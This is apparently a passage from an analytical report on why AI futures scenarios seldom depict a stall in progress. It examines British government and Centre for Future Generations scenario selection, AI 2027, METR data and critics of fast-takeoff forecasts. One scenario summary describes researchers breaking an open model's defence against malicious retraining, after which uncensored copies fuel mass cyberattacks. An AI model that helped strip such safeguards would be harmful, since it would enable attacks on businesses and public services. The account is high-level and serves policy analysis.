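The office is still interested in slow progress. Two of its five current scenarios describe a slowdown, though none describes a true stall. One of the two, Open Frontier, grew out of a scenario called "AI Wild West", and the office cut its capability score from 3 to 1 so that it would represent a slowdown.

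Departments can drop even the slowdowns when they use the scenarios. The office reports that the Department of Health and Social Care, in adapting the set for its own planning, assumed high AI capability and kept only the three scenarios in which progress continues or accelerates. The department reasoned that advanced AI will exist either way, so the important question for health and care is how Britain deploys and governs it. That may be a sensible bet, but the office never estimated how likely the slower scenarios were, so the department had no published probability to support dropping them.

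### Whether low probability explains the shortage

If writers neglect stalls because they seem improbable, stall scenarios should have become rarer as evidence of rapid progress mounted. The timing partly fits, since the dated stories in the earlier count all come from 2025 and the institutional scenario sets of 2026 contain no new detailed stall. With so few texts, though, this could easily be chance.

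Improbability can't be the whole reason these scenarios are scarce, because they were already scarce in 2025, when a stall looked considerably more plausible than it does now. Hobbs and colleagues noted signs that making models larger was already producing weaker gains than developers had expected, and that training them to reason might not help much beyond mathematics and coding. Yet the earlier count found only one dated story from that year in which AI levels off for long, and it was short.

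The idea that a stall is too unlikely to write about also doesn't explain why existing stall scenarios lack detail. Hobbs and colleagues considered a stall plausible, but they left events and decisions out of all four of their trajectories, including the stall.

Planners also don't usually ignore a future just because it is unlikely. The Government Office for Science recommends testing policies against low-probability, high-impact shocks. One of its categories is trends that people expect to continue but that might not. Continued improvement in frontier AI would be an obvious example, but the office instead uses the possibility that the big technology companies might not stay at or near the frontier.

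A planner might still argue that a stall deserves less preparation than an AI takeover because much less is at stake. That argument would need to be made separately from any claim about probability.

Not everyone accepts the evidence for very fast progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. For the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, estimates derived from METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The estimates in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 110 times both companies' figures. Naam adds that between June and October, OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly than either forecast implied.

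This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon do years of work unaided. METR finds that AI agents do worse on messy tasks, and explains that its tasks resemble work for a new hire with little context. But OpenAI's figure was still rising, so Naam's evidence suggests progress will be slower than forecast and offers little support for a stall. People who reject *AI 2027* on these grounds have no particular reason to write about frontier AI halting, and are more likely to write about slow diffusion or about steady improvement that takes longer than enthusiasts expect.

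### What could still stop progress

Rapid recent growth is weak evidence about where growth ends. METR explains on its time-horizon page why it fits an exponential curve rather than a logistic one, which rises steeply and then levels off. It has seen no sign of the growth slowing, and the early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the final level. The chart would look the same today whether the plateau were two doublings away or twenty.

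The cost of training is the most obvious reason to expect a limit. Hobbs and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of the computing power used to train frontier models rose 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024. According to the Government Office for Science, the largest training runs will probably cost more than $1 billion by 2027. If costs kept growing at the same rate, a run in 2032 would cost about $170 billion. By 2030 the largest runs might also need 6 gigawatts of power. All American data centres together used about 20 gigawatts when that estimate was made.

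Developers could raise such sums only if investors expected larger returns. The Government Office for Science also cites an estimate that models will take longer to develop as they grow, which would delay those returns and might discourage investment. A stall of this kind could begin while AI is still improving, because the next model costs more than anyone will pay.

Better algorithms might make up for a limit on spending, and AI systems that do research could find them faster. Davidson (2026) examines this possibility in *Updates from METR report*. AI has already roughly doubled the pace of progress by adding research labour, without a shortage of computing power preventing it, and Davidson thinks this rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. But researchers need computing power to run experiments, so a shortage could still start to slow progress later, which Davidson always considered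 the most plausible version of the bottleneck argument.

Davidson also mentions that some algorithms may work only at large scale. If many of the best ones do, developers who can't afford larger training runs would also lose much of their algorithmic progress. Hobbs and colleagues found conflicting analyses of this question. One suggests that the most important recent innovations did little for small systems, but according to another, limits on computing power wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

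AI's weak judgement could also become a bottleneck. The Government Office for Science expects that fully automating AI research will require systems that can handle tasks whose results are hard to check. Without such systems, people would still have to decide what to try next, which would slow down an otherwise automated laboratory. This might stop research from accelerating, but researchers working at human speed would still make progress.

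Hobbs and colleagues likewise think that some useful new algorithms are likely by 2030, and that even disappointing gains from scale would be progress. Technical limits on their own therefore seem more likely to cause a slowdown than a stall.

A political shock could stop progress more abruptly, and measurements of AI capabilities are almost no help in estimating how likely one is. Taiwan makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips, according to the Government Office for Science, and a blockade would cut off the supply however fast models had been improving. Rapid progress might make a deliberate halt more likely by frightening governments or developers. Mowshowitz, who finds METR's results alarming, writes that "we could stop the labs" or that the labs could choose to stop. Frontier AI would then stall at a very high level of capability, while most investors and customers still expected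 it to keep improving. None of the eight texts counted earlier describes a government halting frontier development.

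## How scenario-building favours dramatic futures

Scenario writers can imagine more futures than anyone will read about, so they discard most of them. How they choose which to keep could make stalls rare in their scenarios even if none of them thinks a stall is unlikely. For example, a team that keeps the futures with the largest consequences will tend to discard those in which little happens.

Two teams, the Government Office for Science and the Centre for Future Generations, have described their selection of scenarios in enough detail to check. Both used morphological analysis, in which a team lists every combination of the key uncertainties and discards those it finds inconsistent or unhelpful.

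### Five British scenarios out of 32

The first British set of scenarios appears in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). The team wrote it quickly to be ready for an AI safety summit in November 2023. The team began with 27 uncertainties, such as access to data, the openness of models and the level of conflict in the world, and grouped them under five headings: capability, access, safety, use and international cooperation. It then wrote two extreme outcomes for 2030 under each heading, which gives 32 possible combinations.

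The team then compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations that seemed especially implausible or incoherent. Experts at its workshops thought, for instance, that unsafe systems fit well with open access, because authorities find it harder to monitor models that anyone can run. Experts voted on the thirteen remaining combinations, and the team kept five that it considered "sufficiently diverse and interesting". In its 2026 account of the procedure, the Government Office for Science instead described these five as the "most diverse and informative".

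An informative scenario helps a planner, while an interesting one may only be fun to read. Neither quality depends on how probable the scenario is. The methodology chapter doesn't list the 13 finalists or the votes, so readers can't tell whether the experts rejected other futures with slow AI progress.

Two further rules could have made a stall scenario less likely to be included. The scenarios had to be "stretching", which GO-Science explains as sometimes uncomfortable or negative and different from what policymakers expect. The team also excluded largely benign futures, because most of its experts thought a good outcome would require government action, and the team had left out action by the British government.

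Yet the scenario with the slowest progress, "AI Disappoints", was included, although members of the public found it the least alarming. A research company showed all five scenarios to 32 people, who preferred this one. One explained that "society is still here, and jobs are still here". The group saw wasted money as the scenario's main risk.

"AI Disappoints" does include some trouble. In 2025 several high-profile systems are late because they keep making mistakes, investors pull out, and the "AI bust" causes a brief financial crisis. Many start-ups fail. Investors move on to fusion energy and quantum computing, where breakthroughs are starting, and AI researchers despair because they think they could fix the problems if they still had the money. Some companies stop telling customers that their products contain AI.

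The options put to the vote did not include a true stall. The lower end of the team's capability scale was "gradual improvement", so 16 of the 32 combinations had slow progress and none had a halt. GO-Science also treated further gains in frontier models as nearly certain and assumed them in all five scenarios. This was reasonable in 2023, when people in the industry expected the next generation of models to use ten times as much computing power. But it means the team excluded a stall because of what it expected over the next few years, before anyone had asked which futures were interesting.

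The 2026 set is also evidence against a simple preference for drama. Two of its five scenarios have the lowest capability score, compared with one in the first set. The Government Office for Science added a fairly hopeful scenario, "Augmented Growth", to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

One of the two slow futures, "Open Frontier", is still quite eventful. Progress slows because a geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Freely available models catch up with the best proprietary ones, so the leading developers lose much of their market value, which sets off a wider correction. Attackers generally stay ahead of defenders. "Slow Burn" is calmer, and according to its summary, AI causes less disruption than expected.

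### Ten endings out of 512 combinations

The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 parameters, each chosen because a change in it could alter major decisions about AI, such as where to invest billions or what to put in an international agreement. It then kept nine that were as causally independent as possible and turned each into a yes/no question. One is whether AI can speed up the whole process of AI research and development at least threefold. Another is whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.

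This step removed most of what a stall scenario would be about. The Centre set aside the data shortage, a global economic crisis, the supply of chips, a Chinese move against Taiwan and a public backlash because it considered them "upstream", meaning that they matter mainly through their effects on other parameters. It set aside job losses and the speed of adoption as "downstream", because they largely follow from the rest. Each choice is defensible, but together they meant that a stall appeared in the grid mainly as a "no" to the question about automated research, without its causes or its effects on ordinary people. The writers restored some of the causes when they drafted "Plateau", in which data runs short and a recession looms.

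Nine yes/no questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and in half of them AI research is not automated. This half covers much more than stalls, since it includes every world in which AI keeps improving but speeds up research less than threefold. The world of October 2026 would probably fall in this half, even though METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before.

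The Centre then looked at pairs and triplets of answers and discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It describes four such groupings, and two of them apply only to worlds without automated research:

- **No scalable alignment.** This means that nobody has a reliable way to make AI systems share their developer's goals once people can no longer check the work. The Centre considers the problem less critical if AI doesn't become very capable.
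- **Escalating rivalry between the United States and China.** The Centre doubts that AI would become a top national security priority without the explosive gains that automated research could bring.

The table shows how many combinations would remain if the Centre had struck out every listed grouping completely.

| After removing | Without automated AI research | With automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
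| Nothing | 256 | 256 |
| No scalable alignment, if research isn't automated | 128 | 256 |
| Escalating US–China rivalry, if research isn't automated | 64 | 256 |
| A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead over China, without an international agreement | 56 | 224 |
| Powerful open models without large-scale misuse | 42 | 168 |

Worlds without automated research would fall from half of the grid to a fifth. The rules on alignment and rivalry cause the whole drop, because the last two rules cut worlds with and without automated research in the same proportion. The Centre publishes no such count and made its judgements heuristically, so the real numbers may differ. It may also have ignored alignment in the slower worlds instead of discarding half of them, but that would leave the same number of distinct combinations, since each pair that differed only in alignment would become one.

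A team whose grid has fewer combinations in which AI progress is slow has fewer chances to notice that two of them would make different stories. However, the share of the grid that a future occupies isn't its probability, and a combination isn't a story in itself.

The rule about rivalry is the most questionable of the four. In "Slow Burn", AI speeds up AI research without fully automating it, yet strategic competition continues. Governments use trade controls to keep AI inputs from one another, and China may overtake the United States. That is close to the kind of future the Centre called unrealistic. Rivalry could get worse once models stop improving, because a country could then gain ground by building more chip factories and power stations, without inventing anything.

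The rule about open models is the clearest example of how a plausible future can be left out. The Centre excluded worlds in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows, "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse matters more for policy and the list had to stay manageable. (Its notation gives the opposite pairing, probably by mistake.) The rule wasn't about stalls, and "A Bright Winter", the stalled ending of "Plateau", comes close to the omitted combination, with free models, rising cybercrime and no catastrophe. But the same reasoning would exclude many stalls, since officials have less to prepare for in a future where less goes wrong.

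Sarma and colleagues recommend that AI planners adopt the defence planners' habit of preparing for contingencies with serious consequences. This habit could also favour dramatic futures. They warn against planning around comfortable futures, and they think that preparing for a hard scenario often produces tools that also work in easier ones. A good emergency committee is one such tool, but an energy ministry may regret building a power station if demand from data centres levels off. Sarma and colleagues also say that planners should look especially for scenarios that lack adequate preparation, and a stall might rank high on that criterion.

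In its final round, the Centre for Future Generations sorted the surviving combinations into about ten groups, asked which were "must-have" scenarios, and merged variations that didn't change the narrative much into other scenarios. This left five scenarios, each with two endings. Progress is comparatively gradual in two of them, "Plateau" and "Big AI", the latter of which has a few companies dominating the market for capable agents. That is a larger share than the arithmetic would give, so the team's judgement at this stage seems to have favoured the slower futures.

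In one scenario, the team had assumed that an AI arms race would end in open conflict. Outside reviewers persuaded the team to add an ending in which the rivalry lasts for years without a war.

But the Centre also left out most day-to-day disruption and most changes within particular industries, to keep the scenarios readable. This probably weakens stall scenarios more than takeoff scenarios. Problems such as a hospital being unable to get its diagnostic software approved are a large part of what happens in a stalled world, while a reader of a superintelligence story won't miss them.

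These choices also affect what readers can learn from the finished set. In a companion analysis, the Centre for Future Generations supports its warning about non-disruptive futures partly by reporting that its scenarios all involve rapid transformation, whatever capabilities they assume. It also cites outside evidence, such as the language-learning company Duolingo requiring teams to show that AI can't do a job before they hire anyone. But the agreement among the scenarios adds little support, because the Centre chose them partly to be thought-provoking. It also considered attaching likelihoods to them and decided not to, so readers can't easily correct for the selection.

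### The other ending of "Plateau"

In "Decentralised Mayhem", the other ending, the huge training run by FrontierAI, the leading company, succeeds in mid-2027 and the stall is over.

FrontierAI's new system can work reliably for long periods. Shares in the top chipmaker jump 20%, and competitors hire away FrontierAI's researchers and learn how it was done. Four months later OmniAI, an American company known for giving its models away, has a system that is nearly as good. OmniAI's system is also very persuasive and can find obscure flaws in software, so the company hesitates to release it.

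After a fierce internal argument, OmniAI releases the model but withholds the software that makes it a reliable agent, and builds in a defence against malicious retraining. Volunteers soon write their own agent software, but the defence holds. Civil society groups ask for regulation, but governments refuse, particularly in Europe, where public services depend on open models to protect sensitive data.

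In December 2027 a group of researchers breaks the defence without making the model worse. Uncensored copies spread, and few people heed OmniAI's warnings. Professional hackers expand their operations, and amateurs can do things they couldn't do before. Ransomware cripples shops, logistics networks and town halls. Attackers then take over thousands of American servers, and the authorities cause billions of dollars in collateral damage by shutting them down.

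Governments finally act in 2028. NATO runs a 24-hour cyber defence hub, the European Union sets up a cyber police force with emergency powers, and the United States, the EU and China ban the open release of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies with closed models sell protection to small businesses, which resent paying for it.

This ending is nearly twice as long as "A Bright Winter" and contains most of the decisions that "A Bright Winter" lacks. OmniAI could have kept its model private, and European governments could have restricted open models before the attacks.

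The Centre for Future Generations says in its technical notes that the cyberattacks in "Decentralised Mayhem" and slower model development afterwards sharply curtail progress in automating AI research. This slowdown has a political cause that hardly any other scenario explores, but the story barely mentions the slowdown because by then it is about ransomware and emergency laws. Slowdowns elsewhere in the set also follow from spectacular events. A major AI incident slows the growth of training runs in "Diplomacy", and an invasion of Taiwan does so in "Hot War".

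### Why a stall is hard to plot

Most stories need characters who want something, a change in their situation and a moment after which they can't go back. A writer can easily get all three from AI that keeps improving. Each new model can do something the last one couldn't, so somebody has to respond, and the response sets up the next chapter.

Many important facts about a stall are things that don't happen. A company doesn't release a much better model, an accountant doesn't lose a job, and two governments don't feel threatened enough to sign a treaty. "A Bright Winter" has several sentences of this kind, including one stating that AI never produces a new biological weapon. That is useful to a health ministry, but it doesn't give the writer an event to build the next scene on.

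A writer can make a stall dramatic by following people who had counted on progress. A utility that has built a gas plant for a data centre nobody now wants, for example, has a motive, a deadline and some unpleasant choices. *Slopworld 2035* gets its plot in much the same way, from investors who would lose too much money if they admitted that AI has stopped improving. But this approach requires knowledge of electricity contracts or corporate debt, which someone who has spent years studying AI may not have.

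Writing a scenario one step at a time can also favour uninterrupted progress, for reasons unrelated to drama. Suppose there is an 80% chance that something seriously interrupts AI progress, split evenly among eight possible causes, such as a war, a recession or a shortage of data. Each particular interruption then has a 10% chance, while uninterrupted progress has a 20% chance. Uninterrupted progress is therefore the most likely single story, even though an interruption of some kind is four times as likely.

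*AI 2027* was written one step at a time. A writer who works this way and always picks the likeliest next step will tend to produce a story of smooth progress, because no single obstacle is ever the best guess. A writer describing a stall has to choose one obstacle out of many, and readers can always object that this one probably won't happen.

### Vivid stories and probability

Each detail added to a story makes it less likely to come true exactly as told, but often makes it more convincing. People who therefore judge the more detailed version more likely commit what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known demonstration, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most rated it more likely that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she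 was a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Experts make the same mistake. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would also be suspended. The second group gave higher estimates, although an invasion was only one of many possible reasons for a suspension.

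Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than the others did.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a related problem when experts on countries such as Canada and Japan worked through detailed scenarios of those countries' futures. As they considered more branches, the probabilities they gave to the alternatives added up to more than 100%. Open-minded experts, who usually forecast better, were more prone to this than those who relied on one big idea, because they could see how almost any story might come true.

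None of this research was about AI, and it doesn't explain why people write one kind of scenario rather than another. A vivid story about a stall should also make a stall seem more likely. But the research does suggest how an imbalance could sustain itself. If planners read ten takeoff scenarios for every stall scenario, takeoffs may come to seem more likely, and the next writers may start from that impression. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require giving similar readers equally detailed scenarios of both kinds.

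Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, has used the Linda problem against *AI 2027*. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, he argues that *AI 2027* gets its persuasive power from thriller techniques, ignores alternatives, and gives no probabilities for the unlikely steps it depends on. To show how quickly the probability shrinks with each step, he supposes that the story needs eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance. The chance of all eight is then 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion.

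This calculation depends heavily on Marcus's simplifying assumption that the steps are independent. The steps in *AI 2027* help cause one another, since better AI researchers are supposed to produce better AI. If the first step has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has an 80% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole story has a chance of about 1%, which is still low but more than 200 million times higher than Marcus's figure.

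The estimates for the individual steps can also be wrong. Marcus thought there was only a small chance that reliable agents would truly advance AI research by the end of 2025. By October 2026, METR had concluded that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration at Anthropic. The development was at most some months late, and Marcus's argument allows for delay, since he says that a missed step pushes back the rest of the timeline. But his figure of 4 in 100 billion covers only the story happening exactly on schedule, and a delayed version is much more likely.

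Multiplying the probabilities of each step, as Marcus does, would count just as heavily against a detailed stall scenario. "Plateau" requires a data shortage, a trade war, failed attempts at artificial data, a shortage of investment and a disappointing training run, all within about two years. If Marcus's argument is a reason to ignore *AI 2027*, it is also a reason to ignore nearly every scenario with dates in it. His complaint about missing alternatives is more useful, because writing a stall scenario would be one way to answer it.

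Marcus's criticism supports the AI Futures Project's view that writing out the details exposes mistakes. He objects that Agent-3, a fictional model in *AI 2027*, arrives only three months after Agent-2, when GPT-5 had already taken more than two years and still wasn't out. He could make this objection only because the scenario gives dates, which forecasts like "AI will improve rapidly" or "AI will plateau" do not.

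### Market crashes and climate change

A liking for drama does not by itself explain which futures writers describe in detail, because they have written little about market crashes. A crash has winners, losers, panics and rescues, and many plausible stalls would include one. "AI Disappoints", "Slow Burn", "Open Frontier" and "A Bright Winter" all include a sharp fall in the value of AI companies, but each keeps the crisis short, and none follows a bank, a pension fund or a half-finished data centre through it.

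GO-Science asks whether slower AI development might reduce investment, which would slow development further. A writer could build a scenario around that loop, but the office leaves it as a question for policymakers.

AI scenarios give little space to a financial crash, even though it could do more harm in the next few years than some of the events they cover at length. The Centre for Future Generations' selection rules suggest one reason. The Centre wanted parameters that would matter to AI governance, and it put a global economic crisis among the background causes and job losses among the effects. Writers whose readers work on AI governance look for drama in which AI itself does something alarming. A financial crash is mainly a problem for central banks and finance ministries, which don't commission many AI scenarios.

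Climate research is a harder test, because its critics complain that it is not dramatic enough. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Their review of past projections suggested that scientists had underestimated important changes more often than they had exaggerated them. They attributed this to professional norms such as restraint and scepticism, which make researchers more afraid of raising a false alarm than of missing a real danger. In 2022 Luke Kemp and colleagues similarly argued that the worst outcomes, including the collapse of societies and human extinction, had received dangerously little study.

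Critics of global environmental scenarios have found that few explore collapse or other sharp breaks. They describe many as extended versions of the present, in which the economy keeps growing and society keeps its basic structure.

The methods can't explain this difference, because climate and AI scenario writers share many of them. The Centre for Future Generations based its approach partly on the standard climate scenarios and, like their creators, began by listing the main drivers of change. If scenario-building always favoured dramatic futures, it would do so in climate research too. Professional norms probably matter more. A climate scientist who predicts a disaster too early may lose the respect of colleagues, while a small AI team that wants to be read has less to fear from a premature prediction.

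But the two fields may have more in common than the critics' complaints suggest. A climate scenario that continues present trends usually describes gradual change, at least for the next few decades. An AI scenario that continues present trends soon becomes extraordinary, because the length of the tasks AI can complete has been doubling every few months. Writers in both fields could therefore be staying close to the trend, even though only the AI scenarios turn out dramatic. A stall would break the trend, as would the climate collapse that Kemp and colleagues wanted people to study.

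This explanation fits the first British set of scenarios better than a preference for drama does. The team included a disappointing, fairly safe future, which the public liked best, and left out a halt in progress because the trend was towards continued progress. A preference for drama more clearly shaped the Centre's work, where the omission of harmless open models is on record. Even there, the rules that removed the most slow futures were based on beliefs about what AI would do, such as that great powers won't race for a technology that can't improve itself.

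## What scenario writers believe about AI progress

The Centre for Future Generations discarded most futures in which AI progresses slowly because of what its team believed AI would do. Other groups that write about AI's future hold similar beliefs, and several of their members advised the Centre. If most writers expect AI to transform the world, most scenarios will describe a transformation, however careful the writers are.

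### Who writes the scenarios

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 looks like", which traced AI progress year by year, and promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, the sequel didn't appear because OpenAI hired Kokotajlo, who then couldn't speculate as freely in public. He broke with the company in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel.

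Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, has built a simple model of what happens if AI can keep improving its own software without more hardware. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model predicts superintelligence in about a year in that case. Convergence Analysis, a think tank with a scenario research programme, has mainly brought writers together. It founded the AI Scenarios Network, an informal study group in which researchers from several organisations criticise one another's scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations took part regularly.

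The Centre also published a list of the experts it consulted, which includes many people who write or model AI futures themselves:

- Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project
- Tom Davidson, of Forethought
- Zershaaneh Qureshi, of Convergence Analysis, and Justin Bullock, who used to work there
- Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, the lead authors of the OECD paper that contains "Progress Stalls"

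These seven make up almost half of the 15 outsiders on the list. The others include researchers from RAND, Epoch AI and several universities and policy institutes. Three of the Centre's senior fellows bring the total to 18, although the Centre says it consulted 20 experts. The missing two may be from Concordia AI, because the Centre thanks it for contributing several people and nobody on the list is affiliated with it.

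The Centre also used the computing forecast from *AI 2027* to set an upper limit on its own estimates of training runs. In effect, it estimated computing power for "Plateau", its stall scenario, by lowering the growth rates of a takeoff scenario. The computing power of the largest run in "Plateau" initially grows 2.5-fold a year, compared with 3.5-fold in the Centre's fastest scenario and 3.4-fold in *AI 2027*. The growth rate then falls more quickly in "Plateau" than in the others.

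The Centre excluded people with direct industry affiliations to keep its advice independent of commercial interests. This did little to widen the range of views about AI progress, since people who leave a company can still hold the expectations they had there. Nobody on the list works for a bank, an electricity company or a business that buys AI, although such people would know most about how a funding collapse might spread. The Centre acknowledges that some perspectives may be underrepresented and that some experts it wanted couldn't spare the time.

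### How expectations shaped *AI 2027*

Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote *AI 2027* because nobody had produced a scenario that they found plausible and that followed AI progress all the way through. When they started, in early 2024, 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could do almost all human work. By publication his median had slipped to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. A long scenario can easily fall behind its writers' beliefs like this. Changing the story's dates, or making the takeoff half as fast, would have taken a lot of work, so the team mostly left them alone.

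The authors could still defend 2027 because all of them considered it close to the most likely single year. One year can be the most likely even when most of the probability lies in later years. In the AXRP interview, which appears to predate the group's 2026 revisions, Lifland gave about a 20% chance that AI would fully automate coding by the end of 2027 and about a 25% chance that this wouldn't happen until the late 2030s or after. Lifland therefore considered the slow futures at least as likely as the fast ones, but they were spread over so many years that no single one stood out as the scenario to write.

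Lifland also worried that always picking the most likely next step would make the story too normal. The team tried to allow for this, but Lifland thinks they should probably have included more surprises.

In July 2026, AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario it recommends but doesn't expect, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. While writing *AI 2027*, the team had tried to produce an ending with a longer slowdown, but gave up because it couldn't make the geopolitics realistic. The team later managed it by having governments act as it hoped they would. Progress doesn't stall in this scenario either. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which introduces an interview with Kokotajlo, describes a "slowdown" in which GDP might double every year. Still, *AI 2040* suggests that writers will work out a future they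 consider unlikely if they want it badly enough, and few people want a plateau that much.

### Why doubters write so few stories

The best-known alternative to *AI 2027* is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, much as electricity did. *Lab vs. Life* explains their reasoning in four steps, each of which depends on the one before: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people choose to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Researchers also need lessons from real use before they can make the next advance. The chess program AlphaZero surpassed every human after a few hours of playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades because engineers had to test each improvement on real roads.

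*AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will diffuse slowly and that this will slow progress somewhat. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a future in which AI is far more advanced than it is now and many people's jobs consist of specifying and supervising its work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They found it strange that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people, because a weak model release doesn't support their argument. Some readers evidently wanted an account of AI progress stalling and treated the essay as one.

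Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they don't write scenarios. They say the *AI 2027* team often asks them what the world will look like in 2027. When they answer that it will look much like 2025, the team asks about 2035 or 2045 and considers it a weakness that they have no concrete scenario. They reply that such forecasting is "only a meaningful activity within" the *AI 2027* team's worldview.

Narayanan and Kapoor end their description of the future where they do partly because they think no one can usefully predict what lies beyond it. Someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about what an industrial society would be like, but could not have predicted computers. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that progress will stop at the world they describe. Because they reject the idea of a sudden takeoff, they expect people to have time to look further ahead once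 that world arrives, and they see no need to do it now.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the social effects of AI are much harder to predict than its capabilities. Their example is Kokotajlo's 2021 story, which was remarkably accurate about the technology but, as Kokotajlo has conceded, mostly wrong about its effects on society. Few people foresaw how popular AI companions would become, while the election manipulation that many had predicted didn't materialise. They think that even if AI stopped improving, nobody could predict its social effects in three to five years.

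That objection is a particular problem for stall scenarios, in which capabilities barely change and nearly all the interesting events are social. However, it applies mainly to scenarios meant as predictions, as *AI 2027* was, and much less to those that planners use to test a pension scheme or a power station. Narayanan and Kapoor want institutions to be resilient, meaning able to adapt to effects that nobody predicted. A few contrasting stall scenarios would be a reasonable way to check whether an institution can do this.

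### Where the two camps agree

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* describes what members of both camps agreed on. They had spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, including Narayanan, Kapoor and Kokotajlo, wrote the paper.

They all thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Yet none would have been very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website. They all expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet. They also thought strong AGI, defined as AI that can do virtually everything as well as the best humans, would probably not arrive before 2029, though *AI 2027* barely agreed.

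They disagreed mainly about what would come later. *AI 2027* treated strong AGI as more likely than not within a decade, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. Neither side argued that AI would stop improving, so someone who follows this debate closely will hear two accounts of what better AI would do, but none of a plateau.

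The agreement about flight booking comes quite close to a scenario of stalled progress. It describes AI that scores very well on tests but still fails at errands, much like the early part of "Plateau". All the co-authors considered this possible, but none of them has written the story of the companies that had promised investors something better.

Part of the agreement no longer holds. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues estimated a chance of between 35% and 65% that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor had conceded that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, and that they would then probably be wrong about almost everything.

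### Which futures people take seriously

History may explain why only some views of AI produce stories. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) divides the debate into "transformationalists", who expect advanced AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics, who don't. It traces the first group back to the Singularity movement of the 1980s and 1990s, whose members expected technological progress to become so fast that human affairs could not continue as before. The writer Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave this group a shared story, in which exponential growth in computing leads to machines that improve themselves. Sceptics never had such a story, and Fisher and Severini describe them as a varied collection of people reacting to others' claims.

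They also distinguish two kinds of sceptic, which helps explain why stall scenarios are rare. Strong sceptics think that nobody can usefully predict technology far ahead. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for instance, limited his estimates of AI's economic effects to ten years. Someone with this view has little reason to write a scenario set in 2035, whether it describes a stall or superintelligence.

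Weak sceptics are willing to make long-range predictions but expect different results. The physicist Theodore Modis argues that growth under competition follows a logistic curve and so eventually levels off. Someone with this view would be a natural author for a stall scenario, but naming the level at which growth will stop is risky. In 2005 Modis suggested that internet use would settle at around 72%, and in the United States it has since passed 90%. He had presented the figure as a rough illustration, but Fisher and Severini now use it as their example against him.

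Fisher and Severini argue that the transformationalists' assumptions entered respectable debate partly through surveys. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected the Singularity movement's arguments and relied on surveys of experts instead. But people who think human-level AI is a silly topic are less likely to answer questions about when it will arrive, a problem Bostrom and his co-author had noted themselves. In one of the surveys, only 31% of those invited responded, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences run by the survey's creators.

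Politicians can then mistake the views of one group for those of experts in general. In 2023, less than two weeks after many AI researchers signed a statement about the risk of extinction, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited their warning as a reason for global action. Fisher and Severini complain that he presented a divided field as a united one. They also blame universities, where historians and social scientists mostly ignored the distant future of technology and left the subject to enthusiasts.

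Their paper is about predictions, but its argument applies fairly well to scenarios. A ministry that wants a story about AI in 2035 will find that one side has decades of practice at telling such stories, while people on the other either refuse to look that far ahead or have no shared story to start from.

None of this shows whether the transformationalists are right, and the evidence has changed since Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025. People who believe in transformative AI may still be more likely to answer surveys, but METR's tests measure what AI can do regardless of what people expect. The history better explains why transformation scenarios had a head start than why people still find them convincing.

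Fisher and Severini also supply some material for a stall scenario. They describe a world of stagnation in which bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, and cite research suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years. This would be a good starting point for a plot in which each laboratory needs more people and more chips to get smaller improvements, until its investors stop funding it.

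### Plateau branches and revised forecasts

People who expect transformation have a good reply to the charge that they consider only one future. Two *AI 2027* authors advised the Centre for Future Generations on the longest true stall story in the earlier count. Hobbs and Docherty, who also advised on it, later published a stall story of their own.

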